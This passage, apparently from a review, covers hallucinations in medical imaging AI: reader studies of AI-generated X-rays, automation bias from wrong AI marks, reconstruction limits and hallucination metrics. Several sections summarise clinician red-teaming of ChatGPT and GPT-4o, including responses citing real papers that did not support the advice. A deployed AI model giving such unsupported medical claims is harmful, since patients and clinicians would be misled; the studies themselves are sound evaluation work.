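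AI models that read X-rays make many mistakes. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested several, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, and a keyword check flagged hallucinations in 62% to 82% of their outputs. The models that make and check an image may also share blind spots. In CSEval, MAIRA-2, RadGraph-XL and the image generator had all learned from the same public collection of chest X-rays and reports. Using a general chatbot as the judge is also risky. In a comparison of eye surgery illustrations described in *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education*, ChatGPT-4o rated the AI-made pictures more favourably than human reviewers did.

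### When clinicians write the prompts

Studies in which practising clinicians freely explore a medical image generator are hard to find. Reith and colleagues work in radiology, but they used a fixed template, and their eight reviewers wrote no prompts. Peng and colleagues came a little closer. They had an expert comment on ten poor CT images, who mostly complained that the kidney stones were too round or looked fake. The researchers used the comments as editing instructions, and the average plausibility score rose from 3.1 to 4.3 out of 5.

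Researchers have more experience with medical language models. For *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) brought together 80 clinicians, students and technical specialists at Stanford. Each table had at least one physician and one computer scientist. Participants wrote difficult but realistic prompts, such as requests to summarise a patient's notes or suggest a treatment.

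The researchers ran 376 prompts through four versions of ChatGPT, all now old, and medically trained reviewers checked the 1,504 responses. They judged 303, or 20.1%, to be inappropriate. A response could fall into more than one category:

| Problem | Inappropriate responses |
|---|---|
| Hallucination or other inaccuracy | 156 |
| Bias | 101 |
| Safety (following the advice could harm a patient) | 71 |
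| Privacy | 31 |

The 20% figure probably overstates the failure rate in ordinary use, because the participants were trying to expose weaknesses. But Chang and colleagues found that the bad responses tended to be subtle and took a long time to verify. In one, all three scientific references were real papers, but none supported the model's advice. Clinicians found this plausible error through prompting and could check it against the published papers, but an invented chest X-ray has no comparable source to check it against.

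*Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller workshop that was closer to the usability process. The 46 participants, 18 of whom had a clinical background, worked in 12 groups for about two hours. A clinician in each group first described their normal work, and the group then considered where a language model might fit into it before writing any prompts.

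The groups reported 32 prompts that led to potentially harmful responses. The organisers later sorted the problems into categories. Hallucination and misreading images were the most common, with six each. One participant gave GPT-4o the same X-ray of a curved spine twice, labelled as before and after surgery, and GPT-4o replied that the spine was now much straighter.

Nobody recorded the prompts that worked well, so the workshop's results don't include a failure rate. When the organisers repeated the recorded prompts on the same models two to four months later, the problem recurred in 27 of 37 attempts. A team that sees a false finding in a generated image might also fail to reproduce it, so the team should save the image as well as the prompt.

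Many other tests of medical language models are less realistic. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies that tried to confuse or mislead such models. Only 11 consistently used questions that a clinician might plausibly ask, and 19 involved experts. The request for toe fractures on a chest X-ray would probably not have counted as plausible.

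### Whether prompting misses plausible false findings

Prompting arguably exposes absurd images but often misses believable ones. A tester who requests a chest X-ray and gets finger bones can record the failure at once, and is likely to publish it because it is striking. A faint nodule takes skill and patience to find, and a tester who misses it records nothing. The examples from Das and colleagues fit this pattern well.

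But a nodule in a supposedly healthy lung contradicts the request just as finger bones do, and is only harder to see. A usability test also relies on people to spot failures by eye, usually in far fewer images. Prompting can make subtle failures easier to detect. Peng and colleagues' pairs of ultrasound scans revealed a missing attribute that neither image would have shown alone. Similarly, a tester could request images of the same patient with and without a nodule, then ask a radiologist who has not seen the requests which is which.

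Generating many images helps only if somebody can check them. Suppose a generator makes 10,000 images of healthy chests and 50 of them, or one in 200, contain a false finding. A radiologist who spent a minute on each image would need about 167 hours. If software first flags 60% of the false findings and 5% of the correct images, the radiologist has about 528 images to inspect, which takes less than nine hours, and 30 of them contain false findings. Even if the radiologist recognises only 40% of those, the team has 12 examples, whereas a usability test with 300 images would contain one or two false findings on average.

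The rates are invented, and the 20 false findings the software missed might be the most convincing ones. Still, it seems fairer to say that casual prompting misses plausible false findings than that all prompting does, because a large, planned search could find many of them.

Such a search would still not show what a lecturer does with a false nodule at the end of a long shift, or that somebody later saves the image in a folder of real cases. Clinicians who write prompts may think of these problems, especially if they first describe their work, as Balazadeh and colleagues' groups did, but they do not see them happen. A large search could, however, supply the realistic false findings that a usability team needs for its prepared images.

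Prompting is much less useful for testing a model that removes noise from a patient's scan. A tester can run thousands of scans through the model but has no written request to compare the results with, and so needs a reference image to identify a false nodule.

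## Experiments in which clinicians judge synthetic images or act on wrong AI output

A planned search with prompts can't show whether clinicians would notice the false findings it turns up. Researchers can test that with a reader study, an experiment in which clinicians judge a set of images under controlled conditions. Most reader studies of synthetic images have instead tested whether clinicians can tell that AI made the image.

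Looking real, matching a label and accurately showing a patient's condition are separate properties of a synthetic image, and researchers can easily measure one and draw conclusions about another. For example, a lecturer who asks for an X-ray with fluid around the left lung may get a realistic image with fluid around the right, and software may add convincing fluid to the scan of a patient who has none.

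### Radiologists who did not expect synthetic X-rays

Tordjman (2026) led a widely reported experiment with 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries. Some were still in training and others had up to 40 years of experience. They judged 264 X-rays, half of them real, in three phases:

1. The radiologists did not know the purpose of the study. They looked at 154 X-rays of the chest, spine and limbs, 77 of which came from ChatGPT running GPT-4o. They rated the technical quality of each image, gave a diagnosis, and answered the question "Did you notice anything unusual about these images?"
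2. The researchers revealed that some of the X-rays were synthetic and asked the radiologists to sort them into real and synthetic.
3. The radiologists sorted another 110 chest X-rays. Half came from RoentGen, a diffusion model that Stanford researchers built to make chest X-rays.

Before the disclosure, seven of the 17 radiologists (41%) reported that the set contained AI-generated images. Some news reports misstate this figure. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that 41% of the radiologists recognised the images as technically poor. Readers could also misread the press release, RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), to mean that radiologists caught 41% of the fakes. The figure is a share of the radiologists, not of the images, and a radiologist who became suspicious of just one of the 77 X-rays could count towards it. With only 17 participants, the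 share among radiologists in general could plausibly be from about 22% to 64%.

The 41% may also overstate how often radiologists would become suspicious in ordinary work. Half of the images were synthetic, so the radiologists had 77 chances to become suspicious, and the researchers then asked whether anything was unusual. A radiologist who gets one synthetic image in a busy week has only one chance to notice it, without anyone asking whether something is unusual.

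Once they knew that some images were synthetic, the radiologists sorted 75% of the ChatGPT set correctly on average, where guessing would give 50%. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%. Their average for the RoentGen set was 70%. *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) reports that one in five AI-generated X-rays escaped detection. If that holds for the ChatGPT set, an accuracy of 75% means that the radiologists also called about three in ten real X-rays synthetic, so knowing about the fakes made them suspicious of real images too.

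Radiologists who specialized in bones and joints were more accurate than the others, but years of experience made no difference. The specialists' advantage fits the clues the radiologists named, most often overly smooth bone with an outer layer of even thickness (47%), then uniform grain (35%) and slightly unnatural soft tissue (30%). Tordjman adds that spines were too straight, lungs too symmetrical, and fractures too clean, often breaking only one side of the bone.

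Most of these clues help identify where an image came from, but not whether it shows the disease correctly. The fractures are an exception, because a student who learned from them might expect every fracture to be a neat line and overlook a messy one.

The radiologists' diagnoses are more informative about harm than their detection rates, though they got much less attention. According to JUCM, the diagnoses were about 92% accurate for both real and synthetic X-rays. Because a synthetic X-ray has no real patient behind it, "accurate" can only mean that the radiologist named the condition the image was supposed to show. So the radiologists mostly read the synthetic images as they would any others. If one had been in a real patient's file, they would presumably have reported a fracture the patient did not have.

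Blum, in *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists*, reports that 76% of the participants did not know that tools like ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays, so they had no reason to suspect that an image was synthetic. That share has probably fallen since the experiment, which ran from April to August 2025.

### Newer generators and other types of scan

Images from generators newer than GPT-4o seem harder to detect. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, four radiologists with four to 20 years of experience judged 320 real chest X-rays and 1,280 synthetic ones from recent OpenAI and Google models. They knew they were looking for AI-generated images but detected only 45% of them, and they mistook 7.6% of the real ones for synthetic.

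The radiologists caught 56% of the synthetic images that the model made from a written description alone. They caught only 34% when the researchers also gave the model a healthy person's X-ray and asked it to add the disease, probably because most of the anatomy and grain in those images came from a real scan.

The researchers then put each missed image of this second type beside a real X-ray of the same disease. The same radiologists picked out the synthetic one 79% of the time for OpenAI's model and 84% for Google's, where guessing would give 50%. The missed images had visible flaws, but the radiologists needed a real image for comparison to notice them.

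Four-fifths of the images in this experiment were synthetic, but the radiologists called fewer than two-fifths synthetic. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two experienced neuroradiologists were even more inclined to call scans of the pituitary gland real. One recognised only 17% of the synthetic scans and the other only 20%. Clinicians seem to assume a medical image is genuine unless something in it is clearly wrong, which is sensible in a hospital, where nearly all images are genuine.

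Detection was better in an experiment by Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams, reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images*. They showed 20 synthetic and 10 real images to 182 radiologists, who recognised 75% of the synthetic ones. X-rays were the easiest to recognise, at 91%, and CT scans the hardest, at 70%. Only 24% of the radiologists recognised the most convincing image, a CT scan of the head. With only 20 synthetic images, the average depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose. As in Tordjman's experiment, years of experience did not help, but radiologists who specialised in the relevant part of the body did slightly better.

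### Whether the image matches its label

A developer who trains software on synthetic X-rays may need an image labelled "enlarged heart" to show one, but not care whether a radiologist could tell it was synthetic. Schuit, Parra and Besa (2025), in *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays*, used the same 480 chest X-rays to test separately whether images looked real and whether they matched their labels. Of these, 160 were real, 160 came from a generative adversarial network (GAN) and 160 from RoentGen. The readers were a radiologist with 13 years of experience, a first-year resident and a third-year resident.

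To test realism, the researchers showed each reader a real and a synthetic X-ray side by side and asked which was synthetic. The readers made a choice 58.5% of the time, and they were right in 50.4% of those cases, no better than chance. The two residents mistook real X-rays for synthetic ones because they did not recognise the pacemakers, clips or catheters in them.

To test the labels, the researchers showed three readers one image at a time with a label and asked whether the label fitted. Each label marked one of four findings as present or absent. The table gives the percentage of images for which a reader agreed with the label, averaged over the three readers.

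| Finding | Labelled present: real | GAN | RoentGen | Labelled absent: real | GAN | RoentGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airless area of lung (atelectasis) | 48 | 40 | 92 | 63 | 79 | 22 |
| Enlarged heart | 85 | 93 | 100 | 70 | 80 | 53 |
| White patch in the lung (opacity) | 42 | 7 | 27 | 93 | 93 | 62 |
| Fluid around the lung | 70 | 61 | 83 | 95 | 98 | 98 |

The columns for real X-rays are essential for interpreting the others. The readers saw an opacity in only 42% of the real X-rays labelled as having one. Schuit and colleagues suspect the image format, because the images were only 256 pixels wide and the readers could not adjust the contrast. A reader's disagreement with the label of a synthetic image therefore does not prove that the generator made a mistake.

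Even allowing for this, the GAN almost never produced a visible opacity when it should have. A developer who trained software on those images would teach it that healthy-looking lungs contain opacities.

RoentGen made the opposite error. When the prompt was "No" followed by the name of a finding, the readers often saw the finding anyway. They agreed that atelectasis was absent from only 22% of the synthetic images that should have lacked it, compared with 63% of the real ones. Image generators often handle the word "no" badly, and Schuit and colleagues tried only one prompt wording, so a different one might have worked better. But a lecturer who types "no atelectasis" would get the same kind of false finding and would probably not suspect the wording.

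The readers agreed with "present" labels for an enlarged heart and for fluid more often on RoentGen's images than on real ones. This could mean that the generator produces mainly obvious cases. Real disease is often faint, so a teaching set without faint cases would be easier than the work it is supposed to prepare students for.

Schuit and colleagues had about 20 images for each combination of finding, label and source, so small differences in the table could easily be due to chance. The gap between 63% and 22% is too large to dismiss as chance.

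When radiologists give a score instead of a yes or no, the result can depend more on the radiologist than on the generator. For matching the descriptions, one radiologist gave ChexGen an average score of 1.41 and RoentGen 0.73, while the other gave them 0.49 and −0.14. Each put ChexGen ahead by about 0.65 points, but they differed from each other by about 0.9 points on both generators. The ratings are decent evidence that ChexGen matched the descriptions better, but they can't establish how well it matched them. Both raters were also co-authors of Ji and colleagues' paper, although they were not told which generator had made which image.

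### Ratings that miss what readers can see

Image quality scores can miss even more. In *SurgRFO*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated X-rays of surgical patients with a sponge or needle fragment left inside the chest. These accidents are so rare that the researchers found only 144 usable X-rays in one health system and 20 in another. Their method first generates an X-ray of a patient during surgery, then generates the object separately and blends it into the picture.

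Two radiologists rated the quality of real and synthetic X-rays from 1 to 5 without knowing that some were synthetic. Neither radiologist's scores differed significantly between the two kinds (p = 0.166 and 0.220). When the researchers then asked which images were real, the radiologists mistook only 30% and 25% of the synthetic ones for real, so they could recognise most of them, although their quality ratings had barely shown it.

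A non-significant difference is also weak evidence that two sets of images are equally good, particularly with only two raters. The quality score does not measure whether the radiologist saw the sponge, which is the part of the image that matters.

The radiologists' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. Hu and colleagues measured how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, and got 0.558 and 0.495. If clinicians in a usability test judge their own accuracy equally poorly, a researcher can't find the errors they missed by asking which images they felt unsure about.

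### Lesions lost from convincing images

In most of these experiments, readers could only judge whether an image fitted its label, because there was no real patient to check it against. In *Generating synthetic CEM from low-energy images using deep learning*, Zormpas-Petridis, Kalantar and colleagues (2026) could check their images against real patients' diagnoses. In contrast-enhanced mammography (CEM), injected iodine makes many tumours stand out on the image. Iodine can cause allergic reactions and is unsuitable for some patients with kidney disease, so the researchers trained a model to produce the enhanced image from one that looks like an ordinary mammogram.

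The researchers tested the generator on 63 breasts from 40 patients. Biopsies or at least a year of follow-up had established which breasts contained lesions, including benign ones. Three breast radiologists, all co-authors, read the real and synthetic enhanced images in sessions at least two weeks apart. They were instructed to report any false enhancement or artificial structure, which the researchers called hallucinations.

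The radiologists reported no hallucinations, but they detected 87.4% of the lesions on the real enhanced images and 72.1% on the synthetic ones. With three readers and 37 affected breasts, there were 111 chances to find a lesion on each type of image. The readers missed 14 on the real images and 31 on the synthetic ones.

Asking clinicians to look for hallucinations would mostly find structures that the model added, because a lesion it failed to show leaves nothing in the image to point at. Zormpas-Petridis and colleagues discovered the omissions only because they had a diagnosis for every patient and counted what the readers missed.

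### Decisions made with wrong AI output

In other experiments, researchers give clinicians wrong output from diagnostic AI, which marks or grades disease on real scans, and record what the clinicians decide. The tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence is called automation bias.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied 10 readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme in Britain, whose median experience was 14 years. Each read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, read them again with commercial software that marks suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 healthy cases that it marked.

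For the 14 cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the software (10 cancers found) to 39% with it (five or six). An eye tracker recorded fewer fixations per second on these cases when the readers had the software (0.44 instead of 0.47), which suggests a less thorough search. The difference is small, however, and all the readers had the software in the second round, so the order could have contributed.

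False marks, by contrast, made readers more accurate on healthy cases. The typical reader correctly cleared only three of the 14 healthy cases alone, but five or six with the software's false marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the 10 readers marked a false cancer alone and only two did so with AI. The software had put three marks on it, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. The low scores may have reassured readers who would otherwise have worried.

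False AI marks misled some of the radiologists in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025). An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst. Nine radiologists each read 20 scans of brain arteries twice, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the software had marked a normal vessel as an aneurysm. The table shows the radiologists' judgements of those vessels, 30 for each level of experience.

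| Radiologists | "Certainly not" an aneurysm, without AI | With AI | Follow-up MRI recommended, without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Very experienced | 19 | 19 | 8 | 6 |

Only the changes among the inexperienced radiologists were statistically significant, and each group had just three people. The software also helped the inexperienced radiologists, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. A hospital might reasonably accept some unnecessary MRI scans in return.

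In interviews with Kim and colleagues, two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. The patient could then have an unnecessary test even though the radiologist read the scan correctly. Accuracy scores would not reveal this kind of harm, which the usability process is good at finding.

### Experience, explanations and warnings

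In most of these experiments, wrong output misled experienced clinicians less than inexperienced ones, but it still misled them. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an older mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In a radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students.

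AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment on whether explanations help, led by Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI grades, then with AI grades plus heatmaps showing which areas had influenced the software. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the grades up or down by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's grade before making their own decision, they accepted the wrong grade in 36% of cases. Heatmaps reduced this to 18%.

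The heatmap session seems to have come last, so practice may explain part of that improvement. An earlier study in *JAMA* found much less benefit. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by over 11 percentage points, and adding explanations reduced the loss only to about nine points.

An explanation can also make a mistake more convincing. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that when language models gave better reasons for their suggestions about chest images, readers accepted more of both the correct and the wrong ones. This is some of the best available support for Granstedt and colleagues' claim that plausibility matters as much as the number of errors, although it concerns written reasons, not images.

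In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane recommends that radiologists form their own opinion before they see the AI's, and calls this the cheapest protection available. The advice is sensible, but his own experiment supports it only weakly. Radiologists who decided first and then saw the AI's grade still changed a correct answer to the wrong one in 34% of the altered cases, barely less than the 36% in which they went wrong when they saw the AI's grade first.

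General warnings may not help much. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. A caution in an image generator's manual would be a similar warning, and it would have less effect if users didn't read it.

Clinicians do not always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either a person or AI. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI than if it came from a person. Some clinicians may find it easier to overrule software than a colleague.

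All of these experiments used far more wrong output than clinicians would normally see in a hospital. Clinicians might therefore distrust the software sooner than they would in practice, where errors are rare and they could become complacent. In an editorial quoted in Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Paola Clauser warns that radiologists who are used to software performing well may overlook a change in its performance after an update. A retrained image generator would pose the same risk.

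### From a wrong mark to a wrong image

Experiments in which clinicians act on wrong AI output can show whether a mistake leads to a missed cancer or an unnecessary scan, which image ratings can't. They can also inform a rough estimate of P2, the chance in ISO's formula that a hazardous situation leads to harm, because for a false finding P2 depends on what the clinician does next. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists recommended an MRI for 30% of the normal vessels without AI and for 70% when the software had marked them. The false marks therefore added about 40 percentage points to the chance of an unnecessary scan. That increase is not an estimate of P2 itself, because an extra MRI rarely injures anyone.

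The figures do not apply directly to image generators, because a wrong mark lies on top of a true image. A very experienced radiologist can ignore the mark and see a normal loop of artery. If a denoising model has turned the loop into an aneurysm, the radiologist does not see a true image, and expertise in reading arteries would lead to the wrong answer. Experience might then give much less protection than it did in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

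However, a false finding in a generated image does not direct attention to the error as a mark does. A radiologist might overlook a small false nodule, which would not harm a patient but would harm a student who receives the image labelled "healthy".

### What an unwarned clinician would probably notice

Participants in the planned session with the teaching-image generator would know the images were synthetic because they would be generating them, so Tordjman's 41% is a poor guide to what they would notice. But nobody would have warned them about false findings, and their task would be to finish a set of slides.

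Clinicians would probably notice that the images look artificial. Radiologists mention features such as smooth bones, symmetrical lungs and tidy fractures when asked, so remarks about appearance might dominate the first interview. Clinicians would also reject most images with grossly wrong anatomy, and most that lacked an obvious condition they had requested, such as a greatly enlarged heart. They would be less reliable at checking for a faint opacity, which readers in Schuit and colleagues' study often missed even in real X-rays.

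Participants are more likely to accept an image that shows a skin fold in place of a collapsed lung. They have requested a collapsed lung and see a line in roughly the right place, so the request works like a wrong suggestion from AI. In Pesapane's experiment, radiologists accepted about a third of wrong AI suggestions. If the eight participants each saw two skin folds and accepted them at the same rate, they would accept about five in total. Chest specialists would probably accept fewer than generalists.

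The false nodule in a healthy chest may be the easiest to miss, because nothing directs the participant to it. The closest comparison is the experiment by Taib and colleagues, in which a typical reader missed more than half of the cancers that the software failed to mark. Those readers were searching for cancer, whereas a lecturer who has asked for a normal chest is mainly checking that it looks normal.

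In the second search, after the researchers reveal that some images have faults, participants would find more of them but would probably also flag some correct images, as Tordjman's radiologists seem to have done. The researchers should count these false positives, or a participant who flags every image will appear to be good at finding faults. They could also show each missed image next to a real X-ray of the requested condition, since side-by-side viewing revealed most of the synthetic X-rays that radiologists had missed.

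Even that would not reveal a lesion that a model has erased from a patient's scan, because a healthy-looking lung is an ordinary sight.

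## Studies that compare generated images with a known truth

People can tell that a model has erased a lesion only if they know the lesion was there. Researchers usually take a full-quality scan, degrade it, use the model to restore it, and compare the result with the original, called the reference image. Hospitals can't make this comparison in routine care because they use the model when they don't have a full-quality scan.

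### Why expertise can't expose every false finding

Suppose a scanner records only the sum of two neighbouring pixels, and the sum is 10. The true pixels could be (5, 5), which is uniform tissue, or (9, 1), where the bright pixel is a small lesion. Both fit the measurement. A model trained mostly on healthy people will probably produce (5, 5), while one trained on people with lesions may produce (9, 1).

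(9, 1) looks like a real lesion because the model learned from real lesions. A radiologist can judge that resemblance but can't tell from the image whether this patient has a lesion. More experience wouldn't help, because the scanner never recorded the information needed to tell.

The same problem occurs in real scanners. Leaving noise aside, write the true image as a list of pixel values *x*, the scanner as a matrix *H*, and the measurements as:

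*y* = *Hx*

Some patterns *n* leave no trace in the measurements, which means that *Hn* = 0. Adding one to the image gives:

*H*(*x* + *n*) = *Hx* + *Hn* = *y*

Adding *n* changes the image without changing the measurements. In the example, *n* is (4, −4), which turns (5, 5) into (9, 1). Mathematicians call the set of all such patterns the null space. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) describes its contents as "invisible" to the imaging system.

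A developer can check that a restored image fits the measurements, but if the scanner recorded only the sum of two pixels, (5, 5) and (9, 1) would both pass. Noise makes the check less strict. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the noise is smaller than ε, a false detail can change the measurements by up to 2ε and still pass. If the recorded sum could be off by 1, a false detail could move the sum up to 2 away from its true value. This matters for models that only remove noise, because a faint nodule can be lost in noise even when the scanner has measured every pixel.

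Suppose two patients' scans both give a sum of 10, and the only realistic images that fit are (5, 5), which is correct for one patient, and (9, 1), which is correct for the other. These images are √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7, apart, so a model that always gives a realistic answer will be wrong by 5.7 for one of the patients. Answering (7, 3) would halve the worst error, but that image matches neither patient and would look blurred. *CHEM* (2025) cites a general result of this kind, that making restored images look more realistic inevitably makes them more uncertain.

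Iagaru and colleagues prove that when several realistic images fit the same measurements, a model whose images always look realistic, fit the measurements and barely vary between runs must get small details wrong for some patients. A better model can't avoid these errors, so the remedy is to take more or better measurements.

They also estimate how large these errors could be without knowing the patient's true image. Their software searches a collection of images for those that would have produced the same measurements, then finds the two that differ most. A manufacturer could use this estimate to decide how much a scan can safely be shortened. But the estimate will be too low if the collection lacks a rare disease.

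Radiologists can catch some errors by eye, but *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) relies on comparison with the original image to find those that look plausible.

### How a training set can add a tumour

In the two-pixel example, the training data determined whether the patient appeared to have a lesion. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) demonstrated this in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* by deliberately changing the training data. Their models converted one type of brain MRI scan (FLAIR) into another (T1).

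One of the models was a CycleGAN, an older design that learns to convert one type of scan into another from two separate collections, without needing both types from the same patient. During training, a second network assesses whether each converted image could belong to the collection of real T1 scans. If every scan in that collection contains a tumour, the second network rejects healthy brains, and the model can get its images accepted by adding tumours. If the collection contains only healthy brains, the model learns to remove tumours instead.

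As a safeguard, CycleGAN requires the model to be able to turn the converted image back into the original. This should preserve a tumour, but a network can hide the information it needs to reconstruct the original elsewhere in the converted image.

The researchers kept the FLAIR collection at half healthy and half tumour images, and trained 11 versions of the model with the share of tumour images in the T1 collection ranging from 0% to 100%. They converted 300 new images, 53% of which had tumours. A classifier found tumours in the converted images more often as the share of tumour images in the T1 collection rose.

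They also tested two methods that learned from matched pairs of scans. The simplest, which only penalised differences between each converted pixel and the true one, was the most faithful. It failed mainly when its training scans contained no tumours.

Cohen and colleagues call their example a "caricature", and few developers would train a model only on people with tumours. The scans came from a synthetic dataset, and a classifier with 80% accuracy assessed the images instead of a doctor. But milder imbalances in training data are probably common, since hospitals mostly scan people who may be ill. Xia and colleagues warn that a model may invent liver lesions if its training scans often contained them. Cohen and colleagues concluded that doctors should not interpret converted images directly, but did not object to using them to train software.

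### False details in sharpened CT scans

Kc and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network on CT scans from six patients to restore images that they had shrunk by a factor of four. On abdominal scans from another patient, the model drew two loops of bowel where the reference image showed one continuous loop. It also added a structure that looked like plaque. Both errors resembled normal anatomy or ordinary disease and became evident only after a thorough comparison with the reference.

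Elsewhere the model showed air where there was fat. Radiologists look for even small amounts of air where there should be none, because it can be a sign of a hole in the bowel. A small area of false air could therefore lead to an unnecessary urgent investigation, or even an operation.

To search for such errors automatically, Kc and colleagues developed a method called sFRC:

1. The software divides the restored image and the reference into small squares, 64 pixels wide in this case.
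2. It measures how well each pair of squares matches at different levels of detail, from broad shapes to fine edges.
3. It notes the level of detail at which the match falls below a set value.
4. It flags the square if the match fails too early. The researchers set this limit using false details that they had already marked by hand, with advice from a medical officer.

They applied the method to 188 images that a scanner's software had processed to look smooth, like the first model's training images, and to sharper versions of the same images. The table shows the percentage of squares that the method flagged.

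| Restoration method | Smooth images | Sharp images |
|---|---|---|
| Simple enlargement, without AI | 36.8 | 39.0 |
| First AI model | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| More advanced AI model | 4.2 | 7.5 |

AI restoration produced far fewer flagged squares than simple enlargement, but it may not be safer. A radiologist can see that an enlarged image is blurred, but may not question a neat but false loop of bowel. Granstedt and colleagues warn about this pattern, in which a device makes fewer but more plausible errors. Radiologists didn't read these images, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the errors would mislead them.

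The more advanced model scored better than the first on standard measures of image quality, but more of its squares were flagged. Some of these flags may be false alarms. The percentages also come from one patient's scans, so they do not estimate how often such models make errors in general.

### False findings in accelerated MRI scans

Taking fewer measurements makes an MRI scan faster but noisier, and AI can remove the extra noise. In *Deep learning reconstruction of accelerated MRI*, Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues (2024) report a case in which this went wrong and the cartilage in a joint falsely appeared to be peeling away from the bone. The paper concerns Deep Resolve Boost, an AI tool sold by Siemens Healthineers. Granstedt and colleagues cite the case as evidence that earlier warnings about misdiagnosis apply to clinical scans as well as simulations, but a single case can't show how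 often such errors happen.

Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study of the same software on accelerated brain scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, but 84.8% of the accelerated scan sequences contained new artefacts, often in the brainstem and deep grey matter.

Many artefacts look nothing like disease, so the 84.8% is not a rate of false findings. Iagaru and colleagues take it to mean that hallucinations are not rare, which goes too far if a hallucination has to be plausible. In two patients, however, new artefacts in the temporal lobes could have passed for disease. Other images from the same examinations showed that there were no lesions.

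Radiologists sometimes have a reference image without realising it, because an MRI examination usually includes several types of scan, and a false spot in one may be absent from the others. This safeguard would probably be weaker if a hospital used the same software to accelerate all the scans.

*The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (Haller et al., 2025) warns that lesions can appear or disappear at very high rates of acceleration. It also lists benefits, including shorter waiting lists and less blurring from patient movement.

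For some purposes, accelerated scans seem to work about as well as conventional ones. Diagnostic Imaging's *Can Deep Learning MRI Have an Impact in Suspected Stroke Cases?* reports a study that found the two interchangeable for detecting recent strokes. Depending on the part of the brain, readers agreed with each other about 91% to 94% of the time with accelerated scans and 93% to 94% with conventional ones. This is reassuring for strokes but is little evidence about cartilage, where the important details are different.

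### The hallucination index and its missing cut-off

Standard measures of image quality are poor at detecting false findings. In *HalluGen* (2025), three common measures gave better scores to sharp images with false content than to slightly blurred images that were correct. The tests used brain scans and photographs of manufactured objects.

Tivnan, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Index*, proposed a measure specifically for false content. It works as follows:

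1. Start with a true image and simulate many noisy measurements of it.
2. Run the generator on each one and collect the restored images.
3. Make a comparison set by adding ordinary noise to the true image, so that it looks about as noisy as the restored images. No AI has touched this set, so by definition it contains no hallucinations.
4. Calculate how far apart the two sets are.

The calculation uses the Hellinger distance between the distribution of restored images, *p*, and the distribution of comparison images, *q*:

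*H*(*p*, *q*) = √(1 − ∫ √(*p*(*x*)*q*(*x*)) d*x*)

(This *H* is a distance, unrelated to the scanner matrix above.) The index is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In a simplified example that ignores noise, the only question is whether a lesion appears at one spot. The true image has none, but the generator adds one in 10% of its runs. The index is then √(1 − √0.9), or about 0.23. If the generator added the lesion in half of its runs, the index would be about 0.54.

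Tivnan and colleagues tested the index on microscope images of brain cells, with 64 simulated measurements of each. Better measurements lowered the index. Removing more noise brought the restored images closer to the truth on average but raised the index, so a hospital that wants the cleanest picture may get more invented detail.

Xia and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they calculated the index for two models that remove noise from PET scans. The model that produced clearer anatomy was also more likely to add false content.

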